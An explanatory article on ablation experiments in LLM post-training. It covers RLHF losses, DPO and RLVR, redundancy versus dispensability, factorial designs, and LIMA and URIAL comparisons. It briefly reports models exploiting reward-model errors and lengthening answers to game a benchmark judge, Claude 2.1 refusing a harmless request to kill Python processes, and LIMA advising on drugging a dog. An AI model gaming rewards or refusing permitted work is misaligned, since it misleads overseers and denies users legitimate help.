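# Ablations of RLHF and post-training: are the ingredients dispensable or redundant?

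## What do post-training ablations remove, and what do they measure?

After its first and longest phase of training, a large language model can only continue text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant. They train it on example answers, collect judgments about which answers people prefer, and reward it for answers that score well. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT.

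An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one ingredient of a system and measures how the result changes. Researchers have run many ablations on post-training and often find that the model's behavior changes little. The meaning of such a finding depends on what the pipeline contains, how the researchers removed the ingredient, and which scores they examined.

### The pipeline

Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of mostly web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a base model and a post-trained model continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.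 Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT pipeline, which later work treats as the standard form. The team hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the labelers wrote good answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

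The second step produced a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. This is the preference data. The team then took an SFT model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The training minimised this loss:

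$$L(\theta) = E_{x\sim D}\left[\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer in the pair. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives an answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. $D$ is the set of human comparisons, $E$ is the average over its prompts, and the sum runs over all pairs of answers to one prompt. The fraction divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine ranked answers does not outweigh a prompt with four. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

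The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. When two answers score the same, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; when it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Adding a constant to every score does not affect the predictions or the loss, and Ouyang and colleagues chose one that set the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations at zero.

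The third step was the reinforcement learning itself, on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{RL}_\phi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)\right]$$

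$\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. $\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen SFT model assigns to the same answer. The first average is over prompts and the answers that the model being trained generates for them.

The logarithm of the ratio is positive when an answer has become more likely than it was after SFT. Its average over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so this term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model only approximates what labelers want, and optimizing too hard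 for its score leads the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, adds ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text ($D_{pretrain}$).

Many post-training ablations amount to editing this line. Setting $\beta$ to zero drops the KL penalty. Starting from the base model skips SFT. An experimenter can also replace $r_\theta$ with something else, such as a program that checks the answer or a coin toss.

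Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 keep roughly the same order of stages but use different methods. Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. The algorithm for that step is often GRPO. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that GRPO omits the second network PPO uses to estimate expected reward and instead compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

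Late pretraining has also changed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models' midtraining, a phase of 100 billion selected tokens, already includes instructions and written-out reasoning, so skipping SFT on such a model does not remove all instruction data from its training.

### Ways of taking an ingredient out

The simplest ablation deletes a stage, but each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. SFT starts from the end of midtraining, DPO from the finished SFT model, the first round of RLVR from the finished DPO model, and the second round from the first. Deleting DPO changes the starting point of both RLVR rounds, so a proper test has to rerun them.

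It takes less compute to score the model at the end of each stage and treat the differences as the stages' contributions. This works for the last stage but can be badly misleading for earlier ones. In an experiment in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), training a Qwen3 model on more SFT examples substantially raised its score right after SFT but did not change its score after the reinforcement learning that followed. Someone who measured only after SFT would therefore credit the extra examples with a large gain that was gone by the end of training.

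Experimenters can also delete a single term from a stage's loss. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports DPO runs with only the loss term for preferred answers, and others with only the term for rejected answers. All other settings and the evaluation stayed the same. This is about as controlled as such experiments get, but the remaining term kept its original weight, so each deletion also changed the overall size of the training updates.

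Other ablations replace an ingredient with something easier to obtain. Ouyang and colleagues replaced all of post-training with a prompt containing worked examples, which they gave to plain GPT-3. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with that prompt 71% of the time, so the prompt closed part of the gap. The team also trained models on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, instead of the labelers' demonstrations, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, these models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts.

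Replacing an ingredient can show which part of it matters. Ettinger and colleagues used pairs of answers in which a strong model wrote the preferred answer and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one. When they trained only on the preferred answers, by plain imitation, the average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the pairs with DPO instead raised it to 72.9. Both runs used the same preferred answers, so the gain depended on the contrast with the rejected ones.

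An experimenter can also keep a stage running but make its signal uninformative. The prompts, number of steps and algorithm stay the same, but the experimenter shuffles which answer in each pair counts as preferred, or assigns rewards at random. Deleting the stage would remove both the labels and the training on answers, while scrambling the labels removes only their information about quality. If the model still improves, the training was enough without that information, at least on that test.

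### What the scores can detect

Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on win rates, for which labelers chose between each model's answers and those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Anything a reader notices can affect a win rate, from accuracy to tone and layout, and the win rate doesn't show which of these made the difference. It is also noisy, since the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most later studies use a language model as the judge, as in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Lambert describes how models tuned for such benchmarks gave longer answers without becoming more useful, which led AlpacaEval to add a correction for length.

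Instruction-following tests such as IFEval set requirements that a program can verify, like a word limit. They measure whether the model obeys, but not whether its answer is good. Task accuracy on mathematics or science questions with known answers measures knowledge and reasoning, provided the grading program can find the answer in the output. Refusal rates need both harmful and harmless prompts, because on harmful prompts alone, a model that has become more careful looks the same as one that refuses everything. Lambert's example of a model refusing harmless requests is Claude 2.1, which declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, though he adds that the system prompt and other deployment choices contribute to such behaviour.

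These measures often move in different directions. The scores below come from three successive checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (judged win rate) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MATH (task accuracy) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
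| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO appears to have done nothing here when measured only by IFEval, but it appears to be the most important of the three stages when measured by AlpacaEval. The effect of an ablation also depended on the measure in the 2022 InstructGPT work. When Ouyang and colleagues left out the pretraining text by setting $\gamma$ to zero, labelers' preferences hardly changed, but the model did worse on public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

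Two measures of the same task can also disagree. *WaferSAGE* (2026) studies a small model that analyses defects in silicon wafers. It reports that the reinforcement learning stage barely changed the score from a language-model judge, from 6.484 to 6.493, but raised a rule-based score by about 11%, from 0.403 to 0.449.

Format causes the opposite error by making an effect look enormous. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), small models that call software tools had 0.0% accuracy without an SFT warm-up, because the grading program could not parse any of their outputs. SFT was clearly necessary for a usable system, but a score of zero doesn't show whether the models could have picked the right tool. Ettinger and colleagues found the same problem in midtraining. When they included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43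 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, it was 46.02. The model could still do the arithmetic, and the drop came mostly from a failure to extract its answers.

Small differences in benchmark scores can be noise. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team ran its evaluations three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.22 on MMLU. A one-point change is therefore unremarkable on GPQA but substantial on MMLU. These figures cover only repeated testing of finished models. Retraining a model with a different random seed adds further variation, but measuring it takes far more compute, so many ablations rely on one run per condition.

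### A stage whose removal barely moves a score

Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model both with and without a DPO stage between SFT and RLVR. The final scores were nearly the same on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (63.1 without DPO and 62.9 with it), and on IFEval (82.8 without and 82.3 with). But before RLVR began, DPO had raised the ZebraLogic score from 57.9 to 60.6, so it had an effect that was no longer visible in the final score. On GPQA, the model without DPO finished at 42.7 and the model with it at 50.2, a gap several times the usual testing noise. The team ran each condition only once. It also filtered the RLVR prompts separately for the two starting models, although it found that the choice of filter made little difference to the model without DPO.

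How we interpret the two flat scores affects how we explain why RLHF worked. If DPO or any other stage is dispensable, the behaviour people credit to it comes from elsewhere, and developers can save the expense. If the stage is redundant, something else in the pipeline produces the same behaviour. In that case, the stage may have been essential in 2022, when it was applied to a base model trained on general internet text, and may become essential again for any behaviour the other ingredients fail to supply.

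Lambert thinks post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do, though he expects this to remain true only of recipes lighter than those at the frontier. He also thinks RLHF and related methods are stages that are hard to do without. The two views are compatible, since a base model can have an ability that still takes a lot of training to bring out. But finding that the removal of one ingredient has a small effect cannot settle either view when the rest of the pipeline stays in place.

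## If removing an ingredient changes little, what could explain it?

Suppose a team retrains its assistant without preference training, and the benchmark average falls from 70 to 68. Preference training may do almost nothing. The drop could also be small because another part of the pipeline has much the same effect, because the benchmark doesn't measure what changed, or because the team adjusted the remaining stages to compensate.

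### Possible explanations

An ingredient is dispensable when removing it changes little even in a recipe that lacks its possible substitutes. A developer can then drop it regardless of the base model or data mix.

An ingredient is redundant when removing it changes little only because something else has the same effect, so a developer can drop either of the two but not both. The substitute may be other data, as when the SFT demonstrations already contain the kind of answer that labelers prefer. It may be another part of the algorithm, as when a low learning rate and a short run keep a model close to its starting point, which is also the purpose of the KL penalty. Or the base model may have acquired the behaviour before post-training, for instance from instructions in its midtraining data.

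*LLM-I* (2025) trained a model to produce mixed text and images, using a rule-based reward, a language model as judge, and a second judge that can also assess images. Removing the rule-based reward lowered the overall score from 8.18 to 4.76. Removing either judge lowered it less, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since the two judges overlap. Removing both judges together would test this explanation, because if they overlap, the score should fall by more than the sum of the two separate drops.

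The test can also hide a real effect. The model may already score as high as the test allows, random variation may be larger than the effect, or the test may not measure the behaviour that changed.

Finally, the team may have retuned the recipe. After removing an ingredient, engineers often change the learning rate, the length of training or the data mix until the results recover. The final score then reflects both the removal and the retuning. This is a fair way to test whether a good recipe can do without the ingredient, but it doesn't measure what the ingredient contributed to the original recipe. Keeping the original settings can exaggerate how much a good recipe needs the ingredient, because those settings were chosen for a recipe that included it.

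Similarly, researchers studying the parts of a single network can either switch off a part of a trained model or train a new model without it. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a study of networks that label sequences, found that the effects of the two methods differed by roughly a factor of ten for some designs.

### The four scores

To tell whether an ingredient is redundant or dispensable, a researcher has to remove it both with and without its suspected substitute present. For example, the ingredient might be preference training, $P$, and the substitute might be assistant-like pretraining data, $A$, such as written dialogues in which one party answers questions helpfully. The four possible models then have scores $s(AP)$ with both, $s(A)$ and $s(P)$ with only one, and $s(\varnothing)$ with neither.

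The leave-one-out effect of preference training is the change in the score when only that ingredient goes:

$$\text{LOO}_P = s(AP) - s(A)$$

Its add-one-in effect is the change when it joins a recipe that has neither ingredient:

$$\text{AOI}_P = s(P) - s(\varnothing)$$

The interaction contrast compares the two:

$$C = s(AP) - s(A) - s(P) + s(\varnothing) = \text{LOO}_P - \text{AOI}_P$$

The contrast is zero when preference training adds the same amount with or without the pretraining data. A negative contrast means the ingredients together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, as expected if they are redundant. A positive contrast means each adds more when the other is present. Swapping $A$ and $P$ leaves the contrast unchanged.

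The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the total gain among the ingredients. Imagine adding the ingredients one at a time in a random order. An ingredient's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it arrives. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, give the general formula, which for a set $N$ of $n$ ingredients is

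$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{s(S\cup\{i\})-s(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of ingredients without $i$, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of such sets with the same size as $S$. Two ingredients can be added in only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects.

The invented scores below show how much depends on the models the team in the opening example did not train. The two columns differ only in the score of the model that had only preference training.

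| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both ingredients | 70 | 70 |
| Pretraining data only | 68 | 68 |
| Preference training only | 66 | 32 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| Leave-one-out effect of preference training | 2 | 2 |
| Add-one-in effect of preference training | 36 | 2 |
| Interaction contrast | −34 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the pretraining data | 21 | 38 |
| Shapley value of preference training | 19 | 2 |

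Both cases produce the same published scores, 70 with preference training and 68 without it. In case 1, preference training can raise the score by 36 points, but it adds only 2 when the pretraining data has already supplied most of that gain. In case 2, it adds 2 points with or without that data, so it is close to dispensable.

A high score for preference training alone would not be enough to show redundancy. If that model scored 66 and the model with neither ingredient scored 64, preference training would again add 2 points in both settings, and the contrast would be zero. Testing for redundancy therefore requires both missing scores, which can only come from a base model pretrained without the assistant-like data. Few teams can afford to pretrain one, although some experiments vary pretraining and post-training together.

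Testing every combination takes less compute when there are only two post-training stages. The Olmo 3 scores on logic puzzles cover all four combinations of DPO and RLVR after SFT. The contrast is the score with both stages, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither, or $62.9-63.1-60.6+57.9=-2.9$. We would expect a negative contrast like this if the stages were redundant, with RLVR supplying whatever DPO had added. But the contrast combines the errors of all four scores. If each score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the contrast has a standard deviation of 3. With a single run of each condition, −2.9 could easily be chance.

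Positive contrasts also occur, and they make leave-one-out effects look too large. *UniSD* (2026) describes a recipe for self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The full recipe scored 85.0% on a set of science questions, against 81.5% for the untrained model, a gain of 3.5 points. Removing its five components one at a time lowered the score by 3.5, 2.5, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2 points, which add up to 8.6. The largest drop came from removing the component that gives more weight to training signals that agree with one another. Without it, the score returned to 81.5%, so the other four components together added nothing, at least in this test.

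Which measure to use depends on the decision. A developer with a fixed base model needs the leave-one-out effect, since the pretraining data is there in any case. Someone who wants to know why RLHF worked on older base models needs something closer to the add-one-in effect. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit, but it can hide how much the effect differs between the two settings. A value of 19 could come from effects of 2 and 36, or from an effect of 19 in both.

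### Duplicate training examples

Researchers in data attribution, who estimate how much each training example contributes to a model, have studied the same problem in detail. Their oldest measure is leave-one-out influence, which Hammoudeh and Lowd define as the change in a model's loss on a test item when the model is retrained without one training example.

When a dataset contains an example twice, each copy has almost no leave-one-out influence because deleting it leaves the other in place. Deleting both could still change the model considerably. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by a vote of the $k$ most similar training examples, the influence of a duplicate can be exactly zero. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) points out that if the dataset holds $k+l$ identical examples, removing $l$ of them changes no prediction.

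*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which the training examples fall into groups of $m$ interchangeable members. Any one member teaches the model everything in its group, and leaving out a whole group lowers performance by $\rho$. If every group has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out influence of exactly zero, although the dataset as a whole is indispensable. The Shapley value of each example is $\rho/m$, because in a random order an example has a $1/m$ chance of coming before the rest of its group, and only the first member adds anything.

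An ingredient can be redundant even if nothing else duplicates it exactly. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) give a regression example in which deleting a data point leaves the fitted curve where it was, because the neighbouring points hold it in place. They explain that deletion removes only the information unique to an example, while the information it shares with others stays in the dataset. Likewise, removing a post-training stage shows only what that stage alone supplies, because anything it shares with the pretraining data stays in the model.

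Adding examples produces the opposite error. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, yet adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Case 1 above has both errors. The two leave-one-out effects are 2 and 4, a total of 6, but removing both ingredients lowers the score by 40 points. The two add-one-in effects are 36 and 38, a total of 74, but adding both raises the score by only 40.

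Heo and colleagues also show that such overlap matters for post-training data. They used influence estimates to select instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3.1 8B. Picking the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than picking at random, because high-scoring examples tend to resemble one another. With an added penalty for overlap, the selection did better than random and beat the earlier methods on five of seven tasks.

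The Shapley value gives a copy of a dataset as much credit as the original. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that someone who merely copies a dataset can therefore claim half its value. The Shapley value also averages over every order in which ingredients could be added, which is artificial for training pipelines because pretraining always comes before preference training. The formula still makes sense for a choice between two bodies of pretraining data, but giving each order equal weight is a convention.

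### A length penalty that helped in one recipe and hurt in another

An ingredient can help in one recipe and hurt in another. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning for small reasoning models needs all the techniques that had accumulated around it. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters in a single stage of 4,380 steps, using GRPO with fixed settings and no KL penalty. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe for the same starting model, averaged 53.1% and used about twice the compute.

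He and colleagues then added ingredients from other recipes. One, taken from *DAPO* (2025), was a penalty on very long answers. The DAPO recipe brought a base model with 32 billion parameters to 50 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. He and colleagues say the penalty works in that setting, but in their own, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% with the penalty and reached 55% without it.

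They suggest that the penalty made the model settle on short answers before it had explored enough alternatives. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are, fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 with the penalty but stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 with the original recipe. The penalty was also largely unnecessary for shortening answers, since without it their average length fell from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 within the first 1,000 steps. The recipe cut answers off at about 15,000 tokens, and those cut off before reaching a result earned no credit, so the limit may already have favoured shorter answers.

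A five-point gap on this test is one and a half problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15% between random seeds when models answered each problem once. He and colleagues averaged over 32 answers per problem, which removes most of that variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points for other models tested in the same way. The five-point gap is therefore larger than the testing noise, and it persisted after the two training curves separated at around step 2,000. However, the comparison has only one curve for each recipe, so variation between training runs could still explain the gap.

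The experiment does not show which difference between the recipes reversed the effect. Their models differ greatly in size, and one recipe starts from a base model while the other starts from a model that had already learned reasoning from a larger model. He et al. also kept all settings fixed when they added the penalty, so the recipe with the penalty might have done better after retuning.

Their second ablation has a missing cell, like those in the invented example. They added a more lenient answer checker on top of the length penalty, and accuracy fell further, to 45%. They didn't run the new checker alone, so we can't tell whether it lowers accuracy by itself or only after the penalty has reduced exploration.

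He and colleagues suggest that some techniques in complicated recipes may only "compensate for issues introduced by prior complexity". If so, such a technique would prove essential to its recipe in a leave-one-out test, even though a simpler recipe would not need it.

### Ceilings and scales

A limit on test scores can produce a negative contrast even when the ingredients aren't redundant. Suppose 30% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, so no model can score much above 70%. Pretraining data that teaches clear explanations might bring a model close to that limit, and so might preference training that teaches accuracy. Adding the second ingredient would then barely raise the score, and the contrast would be strongly negative.

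Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, report a likely ceiling effect. They gave a coding agent extra components to help it write input files for a geology simulator. On the easier tasks, the agent scored 0.910 without the components, and the best combination raised this by only 0.011. On harder tasks, it scored 0.720 without them, and combinations raised this by 0.05 to 0.07. The evidence is thin because each condition had three runs and much of the gain came from preventing a few complete failures. One such failure gave the unaided agent's scores a standard deviation of 0.081, so its average is uncertain by nearly 0.05.

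The contrast also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model makes errors on 50% of questions, and each of two ingredients removes 60% of whatever errors remain. Either ingredient alone brings the error rate to 20%, and both together bring it to 8%. The four accuracy scores are 50, 80, 80 and 92, so the contrast in accuracy is $92-80-80+50=-18$. On a logarithmic scale of error rates, the contrast is zero because each ingredient cuts errors by the same proportion with or without the other. Both scales are valid, so a claim of redundancy is more convincing when it holds on several reasonable scales. In Case 1, redundancy appears on both scales. Preference training alone cuts the error rate from 70% to 34%, but only from 32% to 30% when the pretraining data is present.

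When an ingredient helps in one setting and hurts in another, measuring the score on a different scale cannot remove that interaction. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, built question-answering agents from optional components. Adding a self-evaluation prompt to an agent that already used tools lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. Repeating the comparison ten times confirmed the harm to the small model, but the gain for the large one rests on a single run.

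### When a difference is not statistically significant

The test may be too small to detect the ingredient's effect, and researchers often treat a difference that is not statistically significant as no difference. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components of a reward one at a time and tested each version on 100 questions. Accuracy was 73% with the full reward and between 71% and 75% with a component removed, and the paper concludes that no component is individually essential. But if the two samples are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval around a drop of 2 points runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 10. Comparing the answers question by question could narrow that range, but the averages alone do not rule out a large loss.

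*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains how to support a claim that two methods perform equally well. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The methods count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. A one-sided test is enough to show that an ingredient is unnecessary, because the interval only has to rule out a drop in performance larger than the margin.

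Suppose the score drops from 70 to 68, the margin for a negligible difference is 3 points, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run of each recipe, the interval extends from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2, so the result shows neither a loss nor equivalence. With 18 runs of each and the same averages, the interval would extend from a loss of 3.0 points to a loss of 1.0, which would show that removing the stage causes a real loss, but one just within the margin.

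Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect. With the same variation between runs, a team would need about nine runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 2 points.

The repeats must be separate training runs, not repeated tests of one finished model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran the same fine-tuning recipe with new random seeds and found that training variance was about twice the sampling variance. When retraining costs too much, *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends estimating the noise from the spread of scores across the last few checkpoints of a single run.

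The seed can even affect whether removing a component raises or lowers the score. In one of Liu's runs, removing the memory component from the full agent raised its score from 0.210 to 0.254. Over ten seeds, the same removal lowered the average from 0.177 to 0.170.

### The cost of testing combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of ingredients. With $n$ ingredients that can each be present or absent, it needs $2^n$ recipes, while a leave-one-out study needs only $n+1$. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, which was feasible because changing a prompt or a tool requires no training. Post-training takes much more compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) ran its leave-one-out experiments for 16,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, a leave-one-out study of five ingredients would take 96,000 GPU-hours and a full factorial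 would take 512,000, even if each recipe were run only once.

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues had four components, which allow 16 combinations, and ran the eight that contain an even number of components: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each component is present in one group of four runs and absent from the other four, and every other component appears in two runs in each group. A component's average effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores. On the easier tasks, runs with document search averaged 0.880 and runs without it averaged 0.917, so search lowered the score by an average of 0.037.

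Testing only the combinations with an even number of components saves runs, but it makes redundancy harder to identify. Call the components A, B, C and D. In each of these combinations, if A and B are both present or both absent, then C and D are also either both present or both absent. The design therefore cannot distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D. It can show how much each component contributes on average, but not which two are substitutes for each other. A team that already suspects a particular pair does better to test the four combinations of those two components and repeat each one.

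### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test of redundancy is to remove the suspected substitute too and see whether removing the ingredient then matters. But removing the substitute can also bring the score down from a ceiling, which could reveal the ingredient's effect even if the two aren't redundant. Testing on harder questions helps separate these explanations. Removing the ingredient should lower the score on harder questions if a ceiling was hiding its effect, but will usually still change little if a substitute has the same effect. The table gives the expected effect of removing the ingredient under each change.

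| Explanation | Substitute removed too | Different base model | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensable | Still small | Still small | Still small |
| Redundant with other post-training data or part of the algorithm | Large | Usually still small | Usually still small |
| Redundant with the base model | Large, but requires new pretraining | Large if the new model lacks the behaviour | Usually still small |
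| Test at its ceiling | May become large | Large if the new model scores lower | Large |
| Test too noisy | Unclear without more runs | Unclear without more runs | Unclear without more runs or questions |
| Test does not measure the change | Still small | Still small | Still small unless the new test measures it |
| Rest of the recipe retuned | Large if the old settings are restored | May grow if the new settings suit it badly | No clear prediction |

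## How close do prompted or lightly tuned base models come to RLHF models?

Some experiments replace nearly all of post-training with something that takes far fewer resources, such as a fixed prompt or fine-tuning on a thousand examples. Judges often rate the resulting models' answers about as highly as those of RLHF models. Many researchers treat this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training adds little to what a base model already has.

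### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in many ways, only some of them helpful. If the hypothesis is right, post-training mostly makes the helpful continuations more likely, and a small set of examples should be enough.

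To test this, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing. From Stack Exchange they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any in the first person. They wrote another 200 answers themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and adapted the last 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. Thirteen of the training prompts were harmful or toxic, and the team fully or partially refused these in their answers.

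Crowd workers then compared the finished model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained with RLHF), 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time.

These comparisons cannot isolate what RLHF adds, because none of the RLHF models was built on LLaMA 65B, LIMA's base model. The only other model with that base was a version of Alpaca, trained on 52,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning alone. LIMA beat it using 1,000 examples that were more carefully chosen.

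The choice of examples mattered more than their number. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve it. In live conversations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns, but on only 1 of 46 after 30 example dialogues were added to its training data. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model could already hold a conversation. The 13 example refusals had less effect. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it told a user who planned to drug a neighbour's dog which medicine to use.

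### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer questions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 questions, Llama 2 7B ranked the token chosen by Llama 2 Chat first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that shape an answer's style or begin a refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models agreed more as the answer went on.

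This method makes the models look more alike than they are in use. The base model always continues text that the tuned model has written, so the test doesn't measure whether it would have started the answer the same way. By these figures, a 200-token answer would have about 45 positions where the base model prefers a different token, including about 16 where the tuned model's token is not among its top three. Many of these positions come near the start, where one word can decide whether a model refuses a request. A fixed two-token opening can sometimes match reinforcement learning.

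Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, that leads a base model to answer in this style. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with answers. The answers greet the user, list numbered points where the question allows it, and end on a friendly note. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' answers to 1,000 test prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average of the six ratings.

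| Base model | No examples | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

For Llama 2 7B, the prompt closed about 91% of the gap between the untuned model and the RLHF model. For the other two models, the prompt worked better than the developer's own tuning. Lin and colleagues still think that code, mathematics and interactive agents may need training.

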